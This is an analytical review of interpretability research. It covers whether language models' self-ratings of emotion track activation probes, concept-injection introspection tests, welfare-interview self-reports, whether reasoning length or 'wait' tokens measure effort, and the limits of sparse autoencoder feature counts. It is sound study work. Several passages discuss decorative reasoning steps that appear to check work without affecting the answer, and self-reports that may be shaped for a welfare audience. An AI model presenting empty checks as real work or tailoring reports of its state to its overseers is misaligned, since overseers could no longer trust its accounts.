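The reading after the question comes from a single token, while the reading before it averages over a whole response. To check whether this explains the difference, Martorell and Bianchi also read the probe at the token where the model begins its reply to the user's actual next message. The association with the rating was close to zero there. The stronger association therefore depends on the rating question, not just on reading a single token.

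The rating question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with that next real response. It also mostly changed which conversations scored highest. This matters more than the shift itself, because a shift of the same size in every conversation would leave the happiest conversations with the highest scores. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive responses had a median correlation of 0.50 when no rating question came between them, but the correlation between the answer to the rating question and the next real response was only 0.12.

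A question about the length of the previous response, which doesn't mention feelings, also moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a question disturbs the model's affective state, but I think the interest probe may have detected only that the model was about to write a single digit. Both questions told the model to output only a number, and the instructions that defined "bored" for that probe told the model to keep its responses minimal. The interest scores moved furthest, by more than 5 standard deviations towards boredom after either question. Martorell and Bianchi used the same template for every question, so their results can't rule out this explanation. Asking the model to give its rating in a full, friendly sentence would test it.

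The model could in principle use its earlier activations when it rates its state, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does. Confidence may be different. They cite Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it generates an answer and keeps that representation until someone asks how confident it is.

### Which state does the rating follow?

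Martorell and Bianchi also steered each model along the probe for the concept it was rating, without changing the conversation. The ratings changed in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. They were 0.9 to 2.1 points higher on average under positive steering than under negative steering, depending on the concept. So the number a model gives can depend on activity along these directions. But Martorell and Bianchi also tried 20 random directions in the two smallest LLaMA models, and only four of the eight probes in those models had a larger effect than every random direction.

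The discriminant evidence for the ratings was weak. After the question, a rating had its strongest association with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. The happiness rating accounts for 5 of the 9, which leaves 4 out of 24 for the other three concepts. In the LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The ratings were still somewhat specific, since the associations favoured each rating's own probe more than they did when Martorell and Bianchi shuffled the probes among concepts.

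Ratings of different concepts had an average correlation of 0.23 with each other, while the probe scores had average correlations of −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. A model that tends to give high numbers in some conversations, whatever the question, would produce this pattern. Similarly, the animals' hunger and thirst scores agreed because both came from the activity wheel.

Martorell and Bianchi asked a model to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, and to rate the user and "the assistant" in the same way. The model's self-ratings were nearly as closely associated with its ratings of the user as with its ratings of "the assistant", and for focus they were more closely associated with its ratings of the user. Some overlap is reasonable, because a cheerful conversation might affect both the user and the model, but it would be hard to tell from these numbers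 whose state the model was rating.

Larger models didn't do better on the main tests. Their ratings were no more closely associated with probe readings taken before the question, and no more specific to the right probe, although their ratings of different concepts were less alike. Martorell and Bianchi tested no model above 27 billion parameters and didn't let any model reason before answering, so frontier models might behave differently.

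### Do the probes measure more than tone?

The weak association between the ratings and the probe readings before the question might mean that the ratings don't measure the model's state. Or the probes might measure the tone of a response while the ratings reflect something else, as when a waiter serves a table cheerfully but truthfully rates his happiness at 3 out of 9.

The two checks on the probes don't settle this. In the steering test, the judge picked the response that *sounded* happier, and in the other test the model deliberately wrote in a happy or unhappy way. Both confirm that the probes respond to tone. The instructions used to build the happy side of the wellbeing probe told the model to feel happy and not just act that way, but they also asked for "friendly, encouraging phrasing". The opposite trends and the figure of 2.0% therefore count against the ratings only if a model's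 tone reveals the state it is supposed to rate.

Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure expressed affect, but argue that a rating that doesn't even follow the affect expressed in the previous response is a poor measure of expressed affect. That's true, but the question was how happy the model *is*, and a defender of the ratings can argue that this is different from how happy it sounds.

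Ratings of different concepts correlate with each other, and ratings of the model resemble ratings of the user. Both results count against the ratings whatever the probes measure, though neither is conclusive, since real moods overlap too. We know at least one thing the probes respond to, but nobody has shown that these ratings closely follow any particular state. The steering results show only that the ratings depend at least partly on what happens inside the model.

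A third measure would help, preferably one that doesn't depend on tone or a number. For example, researchers could let the model end a conversation at any point. If low ratings predicted that it would end the conversation and low probe scores didn't, that would be a good reason to trust the ratings over the probes.

### Can a model detect a concept that someone has inserted?

Martorell and Bianchi had to infer the state they compared with the ratings, but Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set it directly by a method called concept injection. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The model then read a prompt explaining that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asking whether it noticed one. On some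 trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream while the model was answering. Lindsey knew whether a concept had been injected, and which one, so could mark each answer right or wrong.

A judge counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said it noticed an injected thought, named the right concept and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes cases in which the injection makes the model write "bread" and the model then infers the injection from its own text. It also excludes a more basic failure, in which a model that is asked what it is thinking about while being pushed to write "love" answers "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything about its own state.

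Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Without an injection, the standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. A yes from Opus 4.1 is therefore much stronger evidence than a no. If a researcher injects a concept on half of all trials, and the model says no whenever it doesn't succeed, then after a no there is still a 44% chance that the researcher injected something.

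Lindsey found that the injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions. But the false-alarm rate depended on which question Lindsey asked about the model's own state. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without an explanation of the experiment, the model said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers under injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

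In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model can use its earlier activations. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's response and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the "bread" vector earlier in the conversation, the model said it had meant to write the word. A model would need this kind of access to rate a past state, though here it used the access to answer a question about one word.

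### Replications with open models

Other researchers have found similar effects in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a replication by Vogel in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a result by Godet in which a model detected injections more often than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of detection in the probabilities a Qwen model gave to possible answers, even though its written answers usually denied any injection. Counting the written answers would therefore underestimate how much information the model had.

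Training can make models detect steering much more reliably. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models that detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts they hadn't been trained on, without false alarms. But this doesn't show that an ordinary model's ratings of its own state are accurate.

The main dispute is about what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald replicated concept injection in open models and examined whether a model might report an injection because the injection makes its prompt seem improbable. They concluded, according to Martorell and Bianchi's summary, that a model can detect that something has changed inside it without identifying what. *Latent Introspection* describes work in which models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to the text they were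 reading.

A general alarm of this kind could explain the yes answers, but it wouldn't help a model decide whether its happiness is a 4 or a 6. Opus 4.1 sometimes named the right concept, which requires more than an alarm, but the injected vector also makes the model more likely to write that word, so it may have named the concept without recognizing its state. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state *as* its own state. Lindsey also found that random vectors at a high strength set off a detection in 9 of 100 trials, and the models then named words with no discernible pattern.

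### Emotion vectors and stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared their emotion vectors with a different kind of self-report. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities it would prefer. They calculated an Elo score, the type of rating used for chess players, for each of 64 activities from 4,032 such questions. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

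The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

These correlations are much stronger than those Martorell and Bianchi found for ratings, but the activities ranged from pleasant to criminal, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. The steering results are also ambiguous, because adding a "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" might make the activity seem hostile without changing anything we could call the model's mood.

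Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that a lasting pattern of activity represents the emotional state of the Assistant, the character that answers the user. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. The model could still combine this information from earlier tokens when needed. But if it does so only when someone asks how happy it is "right now", there may be no state before the question for the rating to measure.

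### Self-reports in welfare assessments

Anthropic compared emotion probes in Claude Mythos Preview with a judge's scores of the emotion expressed in the model's responses to 450 questions about its circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?" The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is), so the probes account for about 3% to 21% of the variation in the judge's scores (the squares of the correlations).

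In one response, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it wasn't exactly distress. The judge rated the response 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, while the activation of depression-related concepts was two standard deviations above average. The probes also respond to emotions that the text merely describes, and this response described one at length, so the high activation doesn't show that the model was hiding distress.

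This comparison leaves out the model's numerical ratings. Anthropic found that those ratings correlated highly with a judge's scores for sentiment in the interviews, which shows that the model's numbers match its words. Anthropic compared numerical ratings with probes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Martorell and Bianchi report that the correlations were moderate at most, and that Anthropic read the probes only after asking the question. If these models behave like the smaller ones, reading the probes before the question would have given weaker correlations.

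The way an interview begins can also change the probe readings. *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that when Anthropic introduced a question to Mythos 5 as part of an interview by its welfare team, the probes indicated more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear. Because emotion probes partly reflect what a model is about to write, Mythos 5 may just have been preparing a more positive answer for the welfare team. Whether or not the introduction changed the model's state, a rating from a welfare interview may not describe its state during ordinary work.

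Comparing ratings across models is difficult because training can change how a model talks about itself. In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic notes a large jump in self-rated sentiment with Claude Opus 4.5. That was the first model for which Claude's constitution, a document describing its intended character, was a large part of training. Anthropic doesn't claim that this caused the jump. But if the training taught Opus 4.5 to describe the same state more positively, its higher ratings don't show that its state was better than that of earlier models.

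More recent models also give very consistent ratings. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's self-rated sentiment was among the highest and most consistent of any model the company had assessed. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports highly consistent ratings across repeated interviews. This is evidence of reliability, but a model that had learned a standard answer would be just as consistent. Mythos 5.1's answers often include a warning that they may be positive only because of its training, but this warning is also a self-report and may come from training too.

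## Do long reasoning and reflective words measure how hard a model is working?

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. A long trace looks like hard work, and so does one in which the model keeps writing "wait" or "let me check". Researchers can measure trace length and count these phrases from the text alone. They have also proposed a count based on activations, which can rank responses by effort differently from the text-based counts.

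*Effort* here means computation that the answer depends on. Disturbing it would change the answer, or would have changed the answer if an earlier step had been wrong. The second condition covers checks, such as adding up a restaurant bill a second time. The second addition counts as effort even if the total stays the same, because it could have caught a mistake in the first.

Effort differs from *difficulty*, which is how likely the model is to get a problem wrong, and from *uncertainty*, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. A model can write at length about an easy question or guess at a hard one after little work.

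### Length and difficulty

The best evidence for token counts as a measure of effort comes from comparing different questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes a study by de Varda and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer, both within and across seven kinds of task. *OckBench* (2025) also reports that OpenAI's models generally wrote more on questions they rarely got right.

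These results connect length with difficulty, but a model might just have learned to write more about problems that look hard. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models from scratch on the steps that A*, a search algorithm, takes to solve mazes. The number of operations A* needs exactly measures how much work a maze requires. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of a model's reasoning trace was only loosely related to this number, and the few cases with a clear relation were close to the training data. The experiment shows how length can fail as a measure, but commercial reasoning models are trained differently, so we can't infer from it how often length fails for them.

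### Long and short answers to one question

Researchers can hold difficulty fixed by comparing several answers to the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per question from ten models. They subtracted the question's average length from the length of each trace, and did the same for accuracy. A trace of 5,000 characters therefore counts as long on a question where traces average 2,000 characters, and short on one where they average 9,000.

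In most models, the shorter traces were more often right, as were traces with a smaller share of text reviewing earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on maths, where traces with a larger share of review were more often right. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the shortest answers to a question were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. However, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy peaks at a moderate length on questions a model solves only some of the time.

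Long traces may still involve a lot of effort, since a person who struggles with a problem and gets it wrong has often worked harder than one who sees the answer at once. Feng, Kempe and colleagues also took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, deleted a line of reasoning that the model had abandoned, and let the model continue from there. Deleting the last such branch raised the chance of a right answer from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gain may come from selection, because any passage in a trace that ended in a wrong answer is more likely than usual to have contributed to the error. But if the abandoned branches did make the answers worse, the extra text was effort, though counterproductive.

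### Do reflections change the answer?

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reflections that eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of these reflections ended with the same answer as before, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, so a count of reflections would be a poor guide even to difficulty.

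d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy signalled by words such as "wait" or "actually", and found them in about 6% of more than a million traces. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with such a shift were right 2.57% of the time, against 16.44% for the rest.

Most of that gap comes from mixing different kinds of problem. The published figures imply that 83% of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On maths problems alone, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without. With the problem held fixed, accuracy was still about 8 percentage points lower when a shift occurred.

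Shifts didn't consistently accompany uncertainty either. When the model's next-token probabilities were more spread out, shifts were more common in crosswords and Rush Hour but less common in maths. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer relation using a probe trained to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations partway through the trace. In 215 of 522 traces on MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A judge labelled 2.0% of the steps in those traces as reconsidering, backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the others. Frequent reflection is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but a single "wait" is very weak evidence. The timing of the reflective steps also didn't reliably match changes in the probe's prediction.

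The same probes suggest that a token represents less effort on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, where questions mostly require recall, Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable only gradually, at about the rate at which the text revealed it. If a model writes 2,000 tokens on a question from each set, the token counts don't show that it worked equally hard on both.

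Preventing a model from writing reflective words has little effect on its accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens with minimal loss of accuracy. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports similar results for a range of models. A developer could therefore bring the count of these words close to zero without making the model much worse at solving problems.

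### Altering one step at a time

A reflection that confirms an answer may be a real check or empty text, and counting changed answers can't distinguish them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the trace off there and made the model answer at once. They then calculated how much the change affected the probability of the model's original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with numbers in those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two effects:

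score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model checks a correct calculation. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the original answer only from 0.98 to 0.97. If the earlier steps contain errors, altering the check lowers it from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. The check gets credit because it would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

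Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores *decorative*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of a Nemotron model's steps left its accuracy largely unchanged, but removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

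The percentages may be too high. Because the model has to answer immediately after the altered step, an early step that sets up a good method may get a low score even if all the later work builds on it. Consistent with this, scores were higher on average towards the end of a trace. A model might also silently correct a wrong number, which would take effort but lower the score. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing effort as defined above, and the pruning results support it. A token count gives a decorative step the same weight as an equally long step that determines the answer.

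### Counting tokens that settle late

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, propose to measure effort by the *deep-thinking ratio*, the share of tokens whose prediction takes shape only in late layers. They calculate it as follows:

1. For each token the model generates, take the residual stream vector after every layer and apply the matrix that normally turns the final vector into next-token scores. This technique, known as the *logit lens*, gives every layer its own probabilities for the next token.
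2. Measure how far each layer's probabilities are from the last layer's.
3. Find the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less. This is the token's settling depth.
4. Count the token as deep if its settling depth is at least 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up. Divide the number of deep tokens by the number of all tokens in the response.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For a layer's distribution p and the final distribution q, it is

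D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

An imaginary model has ten layers and a vocabulary of only "12" and "13". Layers 9 and 10 count as deep. After "7 + 6 =", the last layer gives "13" a probability of 90%. Layers 1 to 8 give "13" a probability of 10%, so their distance from the last layer is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. Layer 9 gives it 20%, and the distance falls to 0.40, which is low enough for the token to settle there and count as deep. If the response has four other tokens that settle at layers 2, 3, 3 and 6, its deep-thinking ratio is 1/5, or 0.2.

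Layer 9 still favours "12" by four to one, so calling the token "settled" is generous. The rule also uses the first layer that comes close enough to the final prediction, so a token counts as settled early even if later layers move away and then return.

Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question from eight model configurations on four maths and science benchmarks. They sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins, then did the same for other measures. The average correlations over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark were:

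| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.594 |
| Number of tokens, sign reversed | 0.594 |
| Average log probability of the chosen tokens | 0.527 |
| Self-certainty (how far predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely) | 0.605 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |

The deep-thinking ratio had a negative correlation in only 2 of the 32 combinations. Sorting responses into bins averages out most of the differences among them, so the correlation across individual responses is probably much weaker.

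### Does the ratio measure effort?

A correlation with accuracy can't establish that Chen and colleagues' measure tracks how hard a model is working, because a model can work hard and be wrong, or answer an easy question correctly with little work. Self-certainty, a measure of confidence, predicts accuracy nearly as well as their measure does. Chen and colleagues also justify their choice of distance partly by its correlation with accuracy. For one model on AIME 2025, a maths competition, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice. Choosing the distance this way makes a high correlation less informative.

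GPT-OSS-120B allows a known-groups test because users can set its reasoning level to low, medium or high. Higher settings produce longer traces and better accuracy, so a measure of effort should presumably rise with them, but the deep-thinking ratio fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher settings the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each needs less revision in late layers. They acknowledge that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings.

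Using a share instead of a total can also reverse a comparison between two responses. In an AIME 2025 example from Chen and colleagues, a wrong answer had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% were deep, and a correct one had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% were deep. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep tokens and the correct one about 710. If each deep token is a unit of effort, the model put more than five times as much effort into the wrong answer, even though that answer had the lower share of deep tokens.

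The ratio helps to choose among answers. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses per problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025 this gave 94.7% accuracy when they calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each response, and 94.0% when they used every token. But a model does little of its reasoning in the first 50 tokens, so a ratio calculated from them can't measure the work that comes later. It may reflect how the model begins its answer.

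The calculation may misjudge when a prediction forms. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that the logit lens agrees less well with trained alternatives as models get larger. A token could therefore seem to settle late only because the final matrix fits earlier layers poorly. Every token also passes through all the layers, however early it settles, and later positions can use what those layers compute. The ratio leaves out any of this computation that doesn't affect the next token.

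*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that too many tokens count as deep for the measure to identify reasoning by itself, so it uses a second measure to pick out the relevant tokens. A more direct test would be to calculate the ratio for the steps that Zhao and colleagues scored. If deep tokens are no more common in steps that affect the answer than in decorative steps of the same length and type, the ratio doesn't measure effort, though it may still be useful for choosing answers.

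## What does a count of active neurons or sparse autoencoder features measure?

The deep-thinking ratio uses activations to decide which tokens to count. Researchers can also count the active parts of the network, and the oldest count of this kind comes from software testing. Testers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, because they can't find a bug in a line that never runs. This measure is of little use for a neural network, since almost any input runs the same lines of code and the learned weights determine the result.

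Pei and colleagues' *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set. A standard test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits. On this view, the remaining neurons might hide faults that the images did not reveal.

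Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that raising neuron coverage didn't reliably give better tests. A year earlier, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had reached a similarly negative result about robustness. Other researchers refined the count. One version divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines another, which counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer at least once. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes measures that count pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Coverage measures are still used for image models, for example in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition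 via Coverage Test* (2025).

Neuron coverage would be a poor guide to what a network represents about one input, and it was never meant to show that. Unlike a line of code, which does one definite thing, a single neuron often fires for several unrelated concepts, so two inputs can activate the same neurons for different reasons. A strange input can also activate new neurons without revealing a fault.

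### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts that share neurons. Let x be an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token. The autoencoder calculates

z = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

The first line gives every feature a score. The function σ then sets some of the scores to zero, for example all the negative ones, and the positive numbers that remain in z are the active features. The second line multiplies each active feature's direction (a column of W₂) by its number and adds up the results. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b and c to make

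‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. At the token "Canada", we might hope for features that represent "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*.

After training, a researcher or a language model labels a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing a short description. Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that human descriptions are subjective, and that automated scoring rates the description, not the feature. A label is therefore a guess based on a feature's strongest activations, whereas a count usually includes every activation above zero, however weak.

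### Who decides how many features fire?

The person who trains the autoencoder chooses the average number of active features per token, called L0. In some designs they set it indirectly, through λ. In a *TopK* autoencoder they set a number k, and σ keeps only the k highest scores on each token. Suppose a researcher finds 60 active features on one prompt and 90 on another. A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 would have limited both counts to at most 32.

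Other designs limit the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, or give each feature its own threshold, so the number can differ between tokens. If the same autoencoder has 60 active features on one prompt and 90 on another, something in the activations must differ. The second prompt may involve more concepts, or its activations may be larger, which can push more features over their thresholds. But the average over all text depends mostly on the settings the trainer chose, so a count of 60 from one autoencoder and 90 from another doesn't show that the second model represents more.

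A count can also stay the same while the set of active features changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked whether features of TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, a small older model, stayed active. For rare features, those active on roughly 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% with k = 32 to 49.7% with k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Features active on at least half of the vectors nearly always stayed active.

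Huang and colleagues trace the losses to the cut-off. Features that had only just made it into the top k disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest above the cut-off in 0.6%. So a feature can stop firing when its own score has hardly changed, because a competitor's score has overtaken it. (Some rare features may represent particular wording, in which case they should disappear. The group of rare features also changes with k, because a larger budget makes features fire more often.)

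### What happens when the budget is wrong

If too few features are allowed to fire, the autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by learning features that don't match the underlying concepts. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, the second is present 80% of the time that the first is, and only one feature may fire at a time. When both concepts are present with strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). A feature that points along the first concept reconstructs this as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1, while a feature that points halfway between the two reconstructs it perfectly.

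When the first concept occurs alone, the exact feature has no error, but the mixed one reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.5. The average error over all occurrences of the first concept is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the exact feature and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the mixed one. Training therefore favours the mixed feature, even though that feature matches neither concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was a mixture, and with an L0 of 18, many were correct but others were mixed. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error at an L0 of 5 would have favoured the wrong one, which had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features.

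Concepts that rarely occur together cause a similar problem. If the budget is too small, the feature for French poetry may include a negative component of the Harry Potter direction, because few texts are about both.

These results also suggest that L0 may have a correct value. In the artificial data, the directions in the dictionary overlapped least when L0 was set to its true value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this overlap to estimate a suitable L0 for Gemma-2-2B, and the estimate matched the value at which small sets of features were most useful for classifying text. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders let too few features fire. If they are right, we could learn something about the model from the average count in a well-chosen autoencoder. But this requires the model's activations to be sums of a definite set of directions, which is still a hypothesis for language models,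 although the artificial data were built that way.

### One concept, one feature?

Even with a sensible budget, the number of active features may not match the number of concepts. In *feature splitting*, several features share one concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) also describes *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept and more specialised features cover them instead.

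Suppose a model represents both "animal" and "dog" at the word "dog". An autoencoder with a separate feature for each needs two active features. If it adds the "animal" direction to the "dog" feature, it can leave the "animal" feature off, which lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Someone who counts active features will then find only one, although the model represents two concepts, and someone who relies on the "animal" feature will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals.

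*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes such hierarchies. It generates artificial activations in a 768-dimensional space from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only if a more general one does. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 features, so at most a quarter of the true features can have their own autoencoder feature. It is deliberately this small because a real model probably represents more concepts than any autoencoder has features.

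None of the autoencoder designs tested did perfectly. The designs that reconstructed the activations best were not the ones whose features best matched the true features. One design, which picks features one at a time, reconstructed the activations well by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. An autoencoder can therefore average 34 active features, the true number, and still have many of the wrong ones.

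### A labelled feature as a detector

*SynthSAEBench* treats each feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. We can also treat a feature as a detector for a label such as "Portuguese". *Recall*, another name for sensitivity, is the share of Portuguese texts on which the feature fires. *Precision* is the Portuguese share of the texts on which it fires.

A feature's precision depends on how common its concept is. If 1% of tokens express the concept, a feature that fires on 90% of those tokens and 1% of the others has a precision of about 48%, so more than half of the firings counted would be mistakes.

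In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 131,072 features of the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represented a given concept, using test texts the agents wrote themselves. The benchmark's reference feature for Portuguese is 41424, but three agents chose 68458 and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose 49607. These three features behaved differently on the texts Sol wrote to test for Portuguese.

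| Text | Feature 68458 | Feature 41424 | Feature 49607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 33.83 | 20.96 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 0.00 | 26.81 | 6.62 |
| English text about the Portuguese language | 3.38 | 33.67 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the passage | 7.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the passage | 28.92 | 8.62 | 4.19 |
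| List of Portuguese words | 0.00 | 23.08 | 5.04 |

Feature 68458 doesn't fire on the restaurant request at all, and it fires strongly on Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese, but someone who saw only the first row would probably pick it. Feature 41424 fires on both Portuguese texts, but even more strongly on English text about Portuguese.

These figures leave out the word list, which isn't ordinary Portuguese text, and at first count any activation above zero. Feature 68458 fires on one of the two Portuguese texts and all three others, so its recall is 50% and its precision 25%. Feature 41424 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, and feature 49607 has 100% and 67%. With a threshold of 5, feature 49607 fires on both Portuguese texts and no others. With a threshold of 10 it never fires, while 41424 still fires on both Portuguese texts. So using a single threshold for a whole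 dictionary, even zero, can favour one feature over another for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Six texts are too few for a reliable estimate. Tan and colleagues also measured the features on 20 texts that the agents hadn't seen, 8 in Portuguese and 12 others. The precision figures below, and the AUROC for 68458, follow from their published activations:

| | 68458 | 41424 | 49607 |
|---|---|---|---|
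| Fires on Portuguese texts | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Fires on other texts | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Precision | 47% | 53% | 89% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Feature 41424 has a perfect AUROC but a precision of only 53%, because AUROC compares activation strengths and the count ignores them. The feature's weakest activation on a Portuguese text was 14.4 and its strongest on any other text was 13.0, so a threshold between the two separates the texts completely. Counting every activation above zero includes seven texts that aren't Portuguese. Adding Sol's English text, on which the feature activated at 33.67, would lower the AUROC to 0.92. The benchmark's creators used the same 20 texts to select 41424, so a good result on them was to be expected.

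It isn't clear what 41424 should be called instead. Its activation was 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil and zero on an English passage about Portugal's beaches and wine.

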